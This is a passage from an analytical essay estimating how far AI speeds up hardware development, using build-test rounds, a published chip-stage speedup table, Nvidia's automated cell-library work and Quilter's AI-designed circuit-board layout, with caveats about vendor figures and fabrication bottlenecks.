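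More output doesn't necessarily shorten lead times. Twice as many mold shops can make twice as many molds, but each mold may still take ten weeks. The benefit would come from spare capacity. At Rolls-Royce, waiting for machines that were busy with regular production took up 30 percent of the critical path, and a company with spare machines could have avoided most of that wait. Spare capacity would also let a company build more alternatives in each round, which raises the chance that one of them works.

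If new facilities halved each build-test round for the outboard motor, from six months to three, the fast-thinking company would finish a program with three rounds in 14.8 months instead of 23.8. With one round, it would finish in 8.8 months, and approval would take up 45 percent of that time. People who expect faster facilities would then also have to explain how institutions could approve products faster.

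They would also have to explain how the facilities get built, since building them is itself a hardware program. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output can't grow much above its current trend until new factories start operating. The supply of high-precision reducers, the compact gear units in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Parts would therefore allow a large expansion, but the first new factories would still take time to build.

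Jones and Tonetti's own model allows for the optimistic outcome. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income suggests the model no longer describes a real economy, but the result shows that weak links slow growth only while they exist. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor also expects much faster growth than in Jones's main scenarios.

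The case for a limit is stronger for a program that starts now, with today's suppliers and regulators. The company can get faster thinking immediately, but it has to use factories that already exist. A program that starts in ten years might face very different build and test times, which would make today's shares of program time a poor guide. The possibility of fewer rounds is the part of the optimistic case that matters soonest, because it doesn't depend on new factories.

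### A published estimate for chips

Estimates for whole hardware programs are hard to find, but Wang's paper gives one for chips, using the same formula with five stages instead of two. The stage shares and speedups are hypothetical, and Wang describes the results as scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031, not as forecasts. The table shows the central scenario for a custom chip, from specification to a finished device that has passed its qualification tests.

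| Stage | Share of original time | Speedup | Share of original time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic design | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Extra record-keeping and coordination | – | – | 3% |
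| Total | 100% | | 68% |

The chip takes 32 percent less time, which is a speedup of 1.47. Wang's conservative scenario gives 1.16 and the most optimistic one gives 2. If the first two stages took no time and the others didn't change, the total, including the extra record-keeping, would still be 53 percent of its original length, a speedup of about 1.9.

The estimated speedup depends a lot on which milestone counts as the end of the program. For a reusable block of circuitry that a company accepts on the basis of computer checks, the central estimate is 1.83, because there is nothing to fabricate. For a system on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory, it is 1.69. If a company reported only the first figure, its customers would expect to be able to buy the chip sooner than they actually could.

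Fabrication changes least in these scenarios. Wang cites a 2021 account from an industry association that a wafer took about 12 weeks to make on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Nvidia and its partners have reported running some of the calculations for the masks used to print circuits 40 to 60 times faster. That could shorten the preparation, but the wafer still has to go through the same sequence of machines.

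A planner can't use the estimate to predict a speedup, because the result depends on hypothetical shares. The estimate also assumes that the stages happen one after another, and it leaves out any reduction in repeated fabrication. Wang suggests that avoiding those repeats could matter more than all the local speedups, and the outboard example is consistent with this. A planner could still reuse the method by replacing the hypothetical shares with ones calculated from the dates of past projects.

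### Design tasks that AI has shortened

Some individual tasks have recently become much faster. One of the largest time savings comes from Nvidia, which designs AI chips. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt its standard cell library, a collection of small ready-made circuits that engineers combine into a larger chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, adapting 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight engineers about ten months. An AI system can now do it overnight on a single graphics processor.

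The saving in effort is about 80 person-months each time. The saving in lead time could be from nothing to almost ten months, depending on how long the rest of the project had been waiting for the library.

Tom's Hardware doesn't say how long that was, or whether any Nvidia chip has reached customers faster as a result. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, called design verification the "really long pole", the stage that holds up the rest. Nvidia uses AI there too, but it still has to emulate its designs and run experiments to check that they work. It also uses AI to explore more design options than before, so some of the gain is going into better chips.

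Software vendors report similar savings. Wang cites an announcement from Cadence, which sells chip design software, that a validation loop went from five weeks to less than a day. Another vendor, Synopsys, reported producing validated logic designs up to 50 times as fast. Wang notes that none of these figures measures the schedule of a whole chip, and that they can't be multiplied together because they cover different tasks with different starting points. Shortening the five-week loop, for instance, can save at most five weeks each time the loop holds up the project.

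A circuit-board example comes closer to a finished product. The company Quilter used its AI to lay out a two-board Linux computer, deciding where each component goes and how copper tracks connect them. *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026) reports that one engineer went from the schematic, the diagram of what connects to what, to a layout ready for fabrication in less than a week. That week doesn't include the thinking that went into the schematic, which was already done.

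PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week* reports that professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the same layout. With the AI, people spent 38.5 hours on it, about an eleventh of the quote, according to VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer*. These figures come from Quilter, which chose the project and sells the tool.

In the earlier electronics example, parts, assembly and testing take eight weeks. One designer working 40 hours a week would need 10.7 weeks for the manual layout, so getting from schematic to test results would take 18.7 weeks. With the AI it would take nine weeks, about half as long. The manual layout was quoted at 238 hours for one board and 190 for the other, so two designers working in parallel could have finished it in about six weeks, for a total of about 14 weeks. The AI version would be 1.6 times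 as fast as that.

The computer also started correctly on the first attempt. PCD&F reports that such projects typically allow for as many as three to five respins, in which engineers correct a board and have it made again. On the same assumptions, each respin avoided would save at least another eight weeks, which could easily save more time than a faster layout.

One working computer can't show how often the AI avoids a respin. If 30 percent of comparable manual layouts worked the first time, a tool that was no better would still have a 30 percent chance of succeeding on its first project, but less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding on three in a row.
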